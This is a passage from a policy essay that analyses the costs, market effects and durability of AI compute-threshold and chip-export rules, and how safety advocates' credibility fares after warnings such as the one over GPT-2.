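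The European duties probably cost more, because a developer has to reduce the risks as well as describe them. If the work took ten full-time employees (an illustrative number) at the same hourly rate, it would cost about $2.5 million a year. That would be a serious expense for a company with 30 employees but a trivial one for Google.

Most of this spending is a cost of AI safety, unlike most of the cost of chip controls. But some of the American paperwork was meant to serve national defence. BIS based its proposal on a law about military supplies and argued that the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough for defence contractors to use.

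### The price of a very large training run

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10^25 operations would then take about 6.9 million chip-hours, or roughly 3,200 chips working for three months. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October rental price at $2.74 an hour in actual transactions with specialised cloud companies and the median advertised price at $3.53.

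| Size of run (operations) | H100 hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $190,000 | $245,000 |
| 10^24 | 694,000 | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $190 million | $245 million |

These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Newer chips would lower them. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the rent of Nvidia's B200 at $3.68 an hour. That chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so a run of 10^25 operations could cost less than $13 million. The table is still about right for older models. Anthropic's chief executive said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $68 million at $2.74 an hour.

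Suppose a university group can spend $500,000 a year on computing and a start-up can spend $5 million. At the lower H100 price, the group could afford a run of about 2.6 × 10^23 operations. It would need 38 times its annual budget to reach the European threshold. The start-up could afford a run about a quarter of the size of the European threshold, and would need 38 times its annual budget to reach California's.

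Cost kept universities from these runs before any threshold did. In the second half of 2023, renting an H100 cost $6.62 an hour according to SemiAnalysis's index, so a run of 10^25 operations would have cost about $46 million. BIS did not send its first survey to AI developers until January 2024. Even researchers with money can struggle to find chips. SemiAnalysis marked one type of H100 rental as sold out from February to April 2026.

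The 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models was the exception, because a run of that size costs only about $190,000 and could finish in a year on one server with eight H100s. BIS planned a separate survey for these models. Its general proposal defined a "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres. If the biological survey had also taken 333 hours, the paperwork would have added about a fifth to the cost of the smallest run it covered, compared with about 0.02% for a run of 10^26 operations.

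A low threshold may still be justified if small biological models are dangerous enough, but it burdens researchers much more than a higher one. General models involve a similar trade-off. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* describes a threshold of 10^24, below the most advanced models of the time, as the most cautious choice but says it might create unnecessary burdens. A well-funded start-up could cross that threshold for $2 million at current prices.

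### Who is above the thresholds

Epoch AI's list, which seems to end in mid-2025, contains 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. They come from twelve developers, none of them a university. Most are large companies such as Google, Meta, Huawei and Saudi Aramco, but the list also includes Mistral, Inflection and xAI, all of which were young companies when they trained their models. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that level.

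Compute thresholds affect a few start-ups, though not typical ones. BIS certified that its 2024 proposal would not have a significant effect on many small businesses, which it described as having at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. A new AI company can have almost no revenue and still raise enough from investors to pay for a $190 million training run. The proposal's paperwork would be a tiny part of such a company's budget, so BIS's conclusion was probably right, even though revenue is a poor guide to what these companies can afford.

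*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that thresholds let regulators target potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers. The price of training compute supports this for thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, at least for now.

### If the threshold stays where it is

The number of models above a fixed threshold rises quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the totals below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

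| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within its ranges, which is encouraging, although they had built the method from data for the same years.

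Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar results by projecting investment in the largest training runs. It forecast around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. The supply of chips has so far grown about as fast as Kumar and Manning assumed. They expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

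Neither forecast translates directly into a number of regulated companies, because both count models, and one large developer may release ten. They include some Chinese models that may never be sold in Europe, but leave out companies that modify existing models and may acquire duties of their own. Both also rely on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, so the count above 10^25 will become less complete as the most advanced models move further above that threshold.

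A start-up cares more about when it could cross the threshold itself. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the start-up with $5 million could afford a run of 10^25 operations in about four years, while the university group with $500,000 would have to wait more than ten.

Prices may not fall that smoothly. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of renting GPUs rose in 2026 even as companies cut what they charged for using their models. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of one kind of H100 contract rose from $1.45–$1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 the following April. Newer chips still do more work for the money, but a shortage can delay the benefit for researchers by a year or two. Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold can keep rising because large companies are buying more chips.

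Governments could avoid most of this growth by raising the threshold. Ansari notes that the AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold but has no formula for updating it automatically. Ansari also cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

Another solution is to tie the threshold to the largest model in existence. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to about 15 new models a year through 2028, with no clear upward trend. In mid-2025 the largest model on Epoch AI's list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A threshold a tenth as high would have covered only six of the 25 models for which the list gives an estimate, and none from Mistral or Inflection.

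A compute threshold that rises as developers train larger models could eventually exempt dangerous ones. If 10^25 operations are enough to produce a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, that model would be just as dangerous after the threshold had risen past it. If no crisis ever occurs, the lost protection does no harm, and a rising threshold is cheaper than a fixed one. Policymakers who want protection against a possible crisis would have to weigh the savings against the added risk.

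### Costs for researchers who never cross a threshold

Cloud companies may pass on what they spend on checking customers, probably by spreading it over everyone's bills. In the US government's high estimate, its 2024 proposal would have cost providers about $93 for each new account. If a provider charged each new customer the full amount, it would add almost half to the bill of a student spending $200, but less than 0.02% to that of a group spending $500,000.

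Delays could matter more than fees. A provider that must verify foreign customers might take two weeks to approve an overseas collaborator, which is a sixth of a twelve-week summer project. Students who use their university's account would probably avoid this, since the university is the customer. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese-owned companies also shouldn't affect most academic projects, because it starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. But a university's lawyers may keep some foreign researchers who have broken no rule off the system altogether, because that is easier than working out who is exempt.

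Fine-tuning creates uncertainty about regulatory duties because a small change to a large model produces something partly new. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or $24 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and almost no academic or start-up project would come close to using that much.

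If the original developer has kept its compute figure secret, the Commission's guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold. For a model that poses systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $6 million. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is 10^23 operations, and a third of that would cost only about $63,000. A start-up could easily spend that much, although its duties would cover only the modification and would be much lighter than those for systemic risk.

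American proposals handled fine-tuning differently. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The BIS proposal counted fine-tuning as training but left unclear whether a developer should add several runs together. A company near any of these limits would need legal advice, and might choose a smaller project to stay clear of them.

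Developers of open models cannot recall a model's weights once they publish them, and anyone can download and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards. A duty to track serious incidents or reduce risks is much harder to fulfil for copies running on other people's computers. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the American reporting rule could burden open-source projects and hinder innovation. The objection is stronger against laws that make developers responsible for what happens after they publish weights, because the reporting rule would not have forbidden publishing them.

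The largest indirect burden on universities could become the loss of open models, which they often study because they cannot afford to train their own. At current H100 prices, training a replacement for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $72 million. If a threshold persuaded even one large company to keep a model like that private, the loss to researchers could exceed the burden of all the paperwork. But companies also keep models private to protect their profits, so it would be hard to prove that a threshold was responsible.

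### What other rules have done to innovation

Nobody can yet observe the long-run effect of compute thresholds on research, but economists have studied other rules that apply only above a certain size. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French labour law, which adds duties when a company reaches 50 employees. They compared the patents of companies above and below that threshold, and examined how companies responded when foreign demand for their products grew, which normally encourages them to invent more.

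Companies just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate and responded less to the extra demand. A successful invention might have forced them to hire more people and take on the new duties. The effect was mainly on small improvements, because a company with a very promising invention could expect to grow far past 50 employees, which would make the extra duties worthwhile.

AI developers could behave the same way near a compute threshold. Suppose a European start-up plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations and expects compliance to cost $2.5 million a year. By trimming the run by about 9%, it could stay under the threshold and also save nearly $2 million in computing rent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. At that rate, they would make up for the missing computing in about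 five weeks. A developer planning a run five times the threshold would have to cut it by 80% to avoid the rules, and would probably comply instead.

The size of the French effect does not apply to compute thresholds. Thousands of French companies have close to 50 employees, while only a few developers train models with close to 10^25 operations. Employment duties also last as long as the company stays large, whereas a developer can decide whether to cross the threshold with each new model. A cluster of models just below the European threshold would be good evidence of avoidance. Epoch AI's list can't show one, because it covers models above the threshold and most of them came out before the duties began.

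Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, had a more sweeping effect on phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked apps in Google's Play Store before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Many apps, most of them little used, disappeared around that time, and developers launched far fewer new ones afterwards. The researchers worried more about the missing launches, because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, and some that never appeared would have been valuable.

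That result is a poor guide to the effects of thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26. The GDPR applied to individuals making apps at home as well as to large companies, and many app developers earned so little that any legal work made them quit. Compute thresholds this high exempt almost everyone in that position. The study is more relevant to the 10^23 threshold for biological models, or to customer checks on every small cloud account. These would reach many people with little money and no lawyer, some of whom might abandon projects that would have proved important.

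## How compliance rules can favour large firms and outlast their purpose

A small cloud company and a very large one may have to build nearly the same system for checking customers, but the small one has far less revenue to pay for it. A rule can therefore weaken competition even if its total cost is modest. Rules also create jobs and businesses that depend on them, which gives the people who work there a reason to keep the rules after the danger has faded.

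### A million dollars for two companies

Suppose two cloud companies, one with $10 million in annual revenue and the other with $10 billion, each spend $1 million on a compliance programme. One provider expected a smaller firm to spend that much setting up the customer checks proposed in 2024. The programme would cost the first company 10% of its annual revenue and the second 0.01%. If the first company's profit is normally 10% of its revenue, it would lose a year's profit.

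The table spreads the $1 million over ten years at 7% and adds the running costs BIS assumed in its high estimate. Both companies check 100 new customers per million dollars of revenue.

| Yearly cost | $10 million company | $10 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the programme | $142,000 | $142,000 |
| Updating procedures | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Checks at $39 each | $39,000 | $39 million |
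| Total | $221,000 | $39.2 million |
| Share of revenue | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The checks cost each company the same share of its revenue, so the whole gap comes from the fixed costs. A large company would probably need a more elaborate system, but even if its fixed costs were 50 times as high, its total cost would be less than 0.5% of revenue. If competition with large companies sets the price of cloud computing, the small company can pass on only about 0.4% of its revenue to customers and must absorb the rest.

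Small companies can avoid part of this by sharing a checking system. A vendor that builds one and sells it to a hundred providers spreads the $1 million among them.

When a customer leaves a small provider for a large one, the small provider's lost revenue is mostly a transfer. Society loses if the remaining companies then face less competition and raise their prices. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already hold two thirds of the market, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). Suppose prices rise by 1% on $100 billion of cloud sales and customers buy 1% less computing. The extra $1 billion or so they pay for what they still buy is a transfer. But they also give up computing that would have sold for $1 billion, and if it would have cost $700 million to supply, society is about $300 million worse off. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small effect on competition could cost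 more than the compliance work itself.

### What banks of different sizes spend

Banks have checked their customers for decades, so their spending gives some idea of how much fixed compliance costs favour large firms. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that 11 banks and credit unions each spent between about $14,000 and about $21 million directly on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. The three smallest each spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, while the three largest each spent less than 1%. Verifying customers' identities was the most expensive task, at 29% of the total on average.

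GAO did not choose a representative sample, and some of the 11 institutions did not fit the pattern. The largest banks spent 0.5% and 0.7%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020), but one large community bank spent only 0.4%. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports that a large credit union spent 4.9%, the highest share of all. GAO attributed such differences partly to the institutions' customers and to how the institutions organised their compliance work.

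Banking Exchange's *Reg burden hits small hardest* describes a similar gap for compliance with all regulations. In a survey of community banks, those with less than $100 million in assets reported spending almost 10% of their non-interest expenses on compliance, compared with 5% for those with between $1 billion and $10 billion.

Small banks therefore seem to bear roughly two to four times the burden of large ones, compared with more than five times in the cloud example. One reason may be that a small bank with few customers can comply with a simple programme if its examiners accept one, as the institution that spent only $14,000 suggests. A small cloud provider might be able to do the same if the rules clearly state what is enough. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the 2024 proposal did not, and expected small and medium-sized companies to operate in constant legal uncertainty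 as a result.

### Websites and their suppliers after Europe's privacy law

A rule can also help large companies by changing which suppliers customers trust. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied this effect after the European Union began enforcing the GDPR in May 2018. Most websites rely on other companies to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. These suppliers often receive visitors' personal data, so a website that uses a careless supplier may break the law.

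The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a VPN to appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers. About three quarters of the drop happened within two days of the deadline, which makes it unlikely that something else caused it. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and the researchers' measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

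By the end of the year, overall supplier use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, though advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated. The rebound is hard to interpret because the industry was growing anyway, and regulators did not fine these websites or suppliers until the end of 2020, so many sites may have decided they could safely ignore the law. With stricter enforcement, the effect might have lasted longer.

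*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google gained market share while most other suppliers lost it. Neither result shows that the large suppliers raised their prices, and Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices.

If selling chips to an unknown cloud company could lead to an investigation, an exporter may prefer to sell to Microsoft, even if the unknown company has done everything the law requires.

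### Rules that name their winners

Some compute rules have given certain companies easier terms. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a company based in the United States or a close ally could apply to become a "universal validated end user". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this status as blanket permission to put chips in data centres in most countries, and gave Amazon, Google and Microsoft as examples of companies that might use it.

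*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 19 certification and policy requirements for approved companies. Many of these would have taken a medium-sized company about as much work as a large one. Larger companies also had higher limits, because each company could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100 chips could have put 70,000 in India, while one with 50,000 could have put 3,500 there.

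The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips sent to Thailand and four other countries, but exempts companies based in the United States if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Nation Thailand warned in *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand.

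Suppose a Thai-owned operator must wait 90 days for a licence to import 1,000 chips that would each rent for $2.74 an hour. It loses $5.9 million in rent, and an American-owned competitor that can import chips immediately may win many of its customers. Most of that loss is a transfer from Thailand to the United States.

The exemption is open to a ten-person American start-up but not to a large Singaporean telecommunications group, so it does not simply favour big companies. In practice, though, the American companies most able to build data centres in Bangkok are probably the ones that already dominate the market. The exemption does not cover the rule's other main control, so these companies still need a licence for data centres that supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese-owned customers.

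### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or part of it, steers regulation to serve its own interests. Patel and colleagues wrote that the Diffusion Rule "was effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They argued that the rule would shift chips from foreign providers towards these companies and threaten businesses that had planned large data centres in middle-tier countries.

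Their own analysis somewhat weakens the charge. They expected most of the largest young cloud companies, including CoreWeave and Nebius, to be unaffected because these companies could expand in allied countries and get licences elsewhere. Small orders needed no licence. The companies most at risk were medium-sized and foreign.

A company can also benefit from a rule it never asked for. Officials who worry about smuggling may prefer dealing with three familiar companies to dealing with three hundred unfamiliar ones, even if no one lobbies them. A claim of regulatory capture requires evidence that the companies that benefited sought the advantage, and the public record of what companies asked for is mostly evidence against that.

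Oracle was a likely candidate for trusted status, yet it campaigned against the Diffusion Rule. In the post *America Last?*, Oracle executive vice president Glueck (2025) asked the government to withdraw the rule and start again with a public proposal and proper consultation. He objected that trusted companies would have to meet a strict American government security standard in data centres around the world and pay outside auditors to confirm it. He said no data centre abroad met the standard, because one of its requirements was American jurisdiction. He also pointed out that a company using its full 7% allowance in each country would exhaust its 25% total for the middle tier after three and a half countries.

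Oracle had an interest in making the status sound worthless, and its earlier post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), acknowledged that trusted companies would get faster access. But Oracle probably would not have asked the government to scrap the whole rule if it had expected a large net benefit.

Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, also opposed the AI diffusion rule. TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash* quotes Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, calling the rule a "sweeping overreach" and reports his complaint that officials had drafted it in secret. Nvidia wants as many customers as possible and gains nothing when a rule favours some of them over others. An analyst told TechTarget that the largest cloud companies also strongly opposed the rule, though he did not say what they had asked officials to change. Microsoft, Amazon and Google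 might have disliked the rule as a whole and still lobbied for trusted status as the least bad version of it.

The customer checks proposed in 2024 are a better test, because their fixed costs would have hurt small providers most. The largest cloud companies could have supported the checks to burden their rivals, but an advisory committee whose study involved executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had recommended against them in 2023. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which mostly represents smaller companies, also objected. It asked the government to withdraw the proposal, or at least define its terms more narrowly and tell providers what would count as compliance.

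Another reply to the charge is that thresholds can be set high. A rule that applies only above 10^26 operations of training compute cannot drive out small developers, because they never reach it. This reply works for training thresholds but not for the remote-access rule. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers that rule's limit low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. The limit equals about 750 H100s. Renting them out around the clock at $2.74 an hour each would bring in about $18 million a year, so a fairly small cloud company with Chinese customers could need a licence.

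### How a rule gains defenders

Companies that fight a rule before it takes effect may defend it ten years later, because by then they have paid for their compliance systems and repeal would let new competitors enter without that expense. Compliance officers would also lose their jobs, and vendors of checking software their market. Johnson and colleagues report that websites' use of privacy-related suppliers more than doubled after the GDPR took effect, while their use of other suppliers fell.

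Government agencies also come to defend compliance rules, sometimes for good reasons. Industry groups want to raise the $10,000 threshold above which banks must report cash transactions. According to GAO, doubling it would have eliminated 65% of these reports in 2018. Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose useful information, and more than 72% of the federal investigators and other staff GAO surveyed said they used bank reports. But the agencies do not pay for the banks' paperwork, so they have little reason to ask whether a report is worth its cost.

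A rule meant to prevent AI catastrophes would be even harder to end if none occurred. After ten years without a disaster, supporters can say that the rule is working and opponents can say that there was never any danger, and the record fits both explanations. A bank regulator can at least look at convictions and ask which reports led to them, but an AI regulator may have no cases to examine.

### What the withdrawn rules show

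The US government has dropped several compute rules quickly, which seems to contradict the idea that rules last too long. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI after about fifteen months. His administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before most companies had to start complying.

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, during which companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS settled one of these questions in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries. In November 2026, BIS removed most of the Diffusion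 Rule but kept some provisions. Morrison Foerster lists a licence exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over certain foreign-made products.

These withdrawals are weak evidence of how hard it is to end an established rule. The Diffusion Rule had powerful opponents and almost no defenders, because no company had yet received trusted status or hired staff to maintain it. A change of president also brought in officials who had no stake in either measure. The older chip controls, from October 2022, have survived the same change of president and become stricter. Inertia is probably not the main reason, since the rivalry with China that led to them has continued.

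A new rule therefore seems fairly easy to undo in its first year or two, especially after an election. Nobody yet knows how easy it would be to repeal a compute rule after companies have spent a decade building their businesses around it.

### Five years or thirty

The present value of a cost, A, paid at the end of each year for n years, with a discount rate of r, is:

PV = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

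The table applies this to a rule that costs $100 million a year.

| Discount rate | Paid for 5 years | Paid for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $3 billion |
| 3% | $458 million | $1.96 billion |
| 7% | $410 million | $1.24 billion |

Keeping the rule for thirty years costs three to four times as much as keeping it for five, after discounting. An official who expects a rule to be temporary may therefore approve one that costs several times as much as intended.

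A narrow rule can still be cheaper over thirty years than a broad one over five. Checking only 500 very large cloud customers would cost roughly $6.6 million a year, or $129 million over thirty years at a 3% discount rate. The government's high estimate for checking all new foreign customers was $171.7 million a year, or $786 million over five years at the same rate.

### Sunset clauses and threshold reviews

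A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the government renews it. Supporters then have to make their case again to keep the rule, instead of opponents having to find the votes to repeal it.

How much an expiry clause saves depends on how often the government lets the rule lapse. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year, expires every five years unless renewed, and can last at most thirty. If the chance of renewal is 50% each time, the expected cost at a 3% discount rate is about $800 million, compared with $1.96 billion for a rule that certainly lasts thirty years. If legislators renew the rule out of habit and the chance is 90%, the expected cost is $1.6 billion, so the clause saves much less. Each renewal also gives interested companies another reason to hire lobbyists.

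Sunset clauses can also weaken protection. A rule could lapse shortly before it was needed, and companies that expect it to expire may delay spending on compliance. Deciding in advance what evidence would justify renewal could reduce both problems. That evidence might include the number of suspicious customers the checks had found, or tests of whether newer models could help someone build a weapon. The agency would have to collect it from the start. American law enforcement agencies have usually not collected such evidence on banks' suspicious-activity reports.

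The effect of a time limit also depends on whether it suspends a rule or ends it. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended parts of an export rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, about six weeks after the government had issued the rule. When a suspension like this runs out, the rule returns unless officials act, whereas a sunset clause ends a rule by default. Companies may have to keep their compliance plans ready during a suspension, and so save less than they would from repeal.

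Reviewing a rule's threshold can limit its cost without ending the rule. The remote-access threshold equals about 750 H100s, which cost about $23 million at $30,000 each. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same capacity would cost about $0.7 million in ten years, and the rule would reach far smaller companies. Officials could prevent this by reviewing the threshold every two years and letting it double automatically unless they publish a reason not to. A review without an automatic change is weaker, because officials can keep the threshold the same by doing nothing.

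## What safety advocates lose if the warning proves wrong

Safety advocates who urged governments to prepare for an AI crisis may lose allies as well as credibility if none comes. Opponents already have a label for them, "the boy who cried AI," which Hendershott (2026) uses as a title. Some of this loss would be healthy, since society should listen less to people who forecast badly. It becomes harmful when people also stop listening to advice that was sound.

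### Forecasts and precautions

If AI has not caused a catastrophe by 2036, anyone who forecast that it would was wrong. But someone who said there was a 10% chance of one, and recommended that governments keep track of AI chips as a precaution, already thought there was a 90% chance that none would happen.

Suppose a listener gives equal weight to a safety advocate who puts the chance of a disaster within ten years at 10% and a sceptic who puts it at 1%. Ten years then pass without a disaster, which had a 90% chance if the advocate was right and a 99% chance if the sceptic was. By Bayes' rule, the listener should give the advocate's view a weight of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%, so the advocate has lost almost no credibility. If she had put the chance at 80%, the same ten years should reduce the weight on her view to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.99), or about 17%.

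Few people judge a warning by the probability attached to it, because they remember the warning and forget the number. They can see the burden of the precaution but not the risk of disaster it was meant to reduce. They may also take a proposal to regulate a model as a prediction that the model will be catastrophic. Advocates sometimes encourage this confusion because speeches full of probabilities rarely persuade legislators.

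### Research on false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory and described the results in a 1984 book. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off and then threatened them again. They reacted less strongly to the second threat.

Tornado warnings provide evidence about the effects of false alarms, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths rose by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings,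 so forecasters could not save lives just by warning more often.

Death counts do not show why people failed to take shelter. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested directly whether false alarms make people less likely to follow later warnings. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice, based on a forecast of the overnight low temperature and a computer's advice. The researchers varied how often the advice turned out to be needless. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the 354 participants showed a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect.

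Other researchers have found only part of the effect, or none. *Cry Wolf Effect?* used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and contradicted earlier research that false alarms make the public complacent. Some studies of hurricanes have found no clear effect either. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm, and a county's actual false alarm rate does not predict the rate its residents perceive, though it does seem to predict how they respond to warnings.

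The effect can be much stronger locally. Nautilus describes Carnation, a town where an evacuation alarm kept sounding when there was no emergency. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents who did not come.

These findings suggest that advocates would lose some trust but not all of it, though the comparison with AI is loose. A family in Alabama hears many tornado warnings, learns within hours whether each was right, and knows that tornadoes exist. A warning about AI may go unresolved for decades and concerns something that has never happened. People therefore have fewer chances to get used to false alarms, but also less reason to believe the first warning.

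### The Year 2000 problem

Precautions that prevent a disaster can also lose credibility, because people see no disaster and conclude that the precautions were unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K.

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them, and common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. An international centre backed by the United Nations tracked countries' progress, and the United States and Russia worked together so that neither would mistake a computer fault for a missile attack. On 1 January 2000 there were scattered faults but no catastrophe.

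Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less on Y2K repairs and also escaped serious trouble. Sceptics reasonably infer from this that richer countries overspent. But countries that started late could use software that others had already repaired, and some relied less on old computer systems. They could also wait for minor programs to fail before fixing them. The fault was real, and some of the money was probably wasted. Many people nevertheless remember Y2K as a panic over nothing, and commentators now ask whether AI will be the next one.

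Advocates of compute governance would find it harder to defend themselves than the programmers did, because the programmers could point to the faulty code they had replaced. If nobody ever used a register of AI chips in an emergency, advocates could not show that it had deterred anyone.

### GPT-2 and the warnings that followed

The best-known AI example began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the delays gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

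People remember GPT-2 as the model OpenAI called too dangerous to release, although the company had taken a temporary precaution against fairly ordinary harms, not predicted a catastrophe. Even sympathetic observers thought OpenAI had made too much of it. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

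The precaution also provoked resistance. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recounts that several researchers tried to replicate GPT-2, and that one announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, suspects there would have been fewer copies if the company had published the model.

Five years later, Clark concluded in *Import AI 375* that OpenAI had foreseen the right kinds of misuse but had been wrong about their timing and severity. Most came much later, with much better models, and had done less damage than he expected. He also thinks OpenAI should have run more experiments. It had tested whether GPT-2's fake news articles were convincing, which helped the discussion, but it had no such evidence for its claim about impersonation. Holding the model back for longer would have achieved little, since by his rough estimate the cost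 of training a GPT-2 fell from at most $100,000 in 2019 to $500 in 2024.

Journalists brought up GPT-2 again in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic had much stronger evidence than OpenAI had with GPT-2. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model did so twice. Simon Willison, a software developer, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he thought the caution was justified this time.

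Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* that many cybersecurity professors considered the model "pretty much more of the same". But German banks consulted the authorities about it, and the Bank of England said testing for AI risks had intensified. People may have been more suspicious because they remembered GPT-2, but they still acted on good evidence.

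Opponents sometimes call a forecast false before its date has passed. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea that human-level AI was imminent had been "effectively proven wrong". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". About a year later, the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a pause in AI development. Sacks had spoken too soon, but advocates still had to spend months arguing against his claim.

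### Limits that models soon passed

Advocates have also proposed compute thresholds that soon looked low. In 2023, The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed audits and strict security for models trained with 10^23 to 10^26 operations. It also wanted developers to commit to pausing or withdrawing models in this range that they could not prove trustworthy. Meta had already released Llama 2 70B, which was above the lower limit, that summer.

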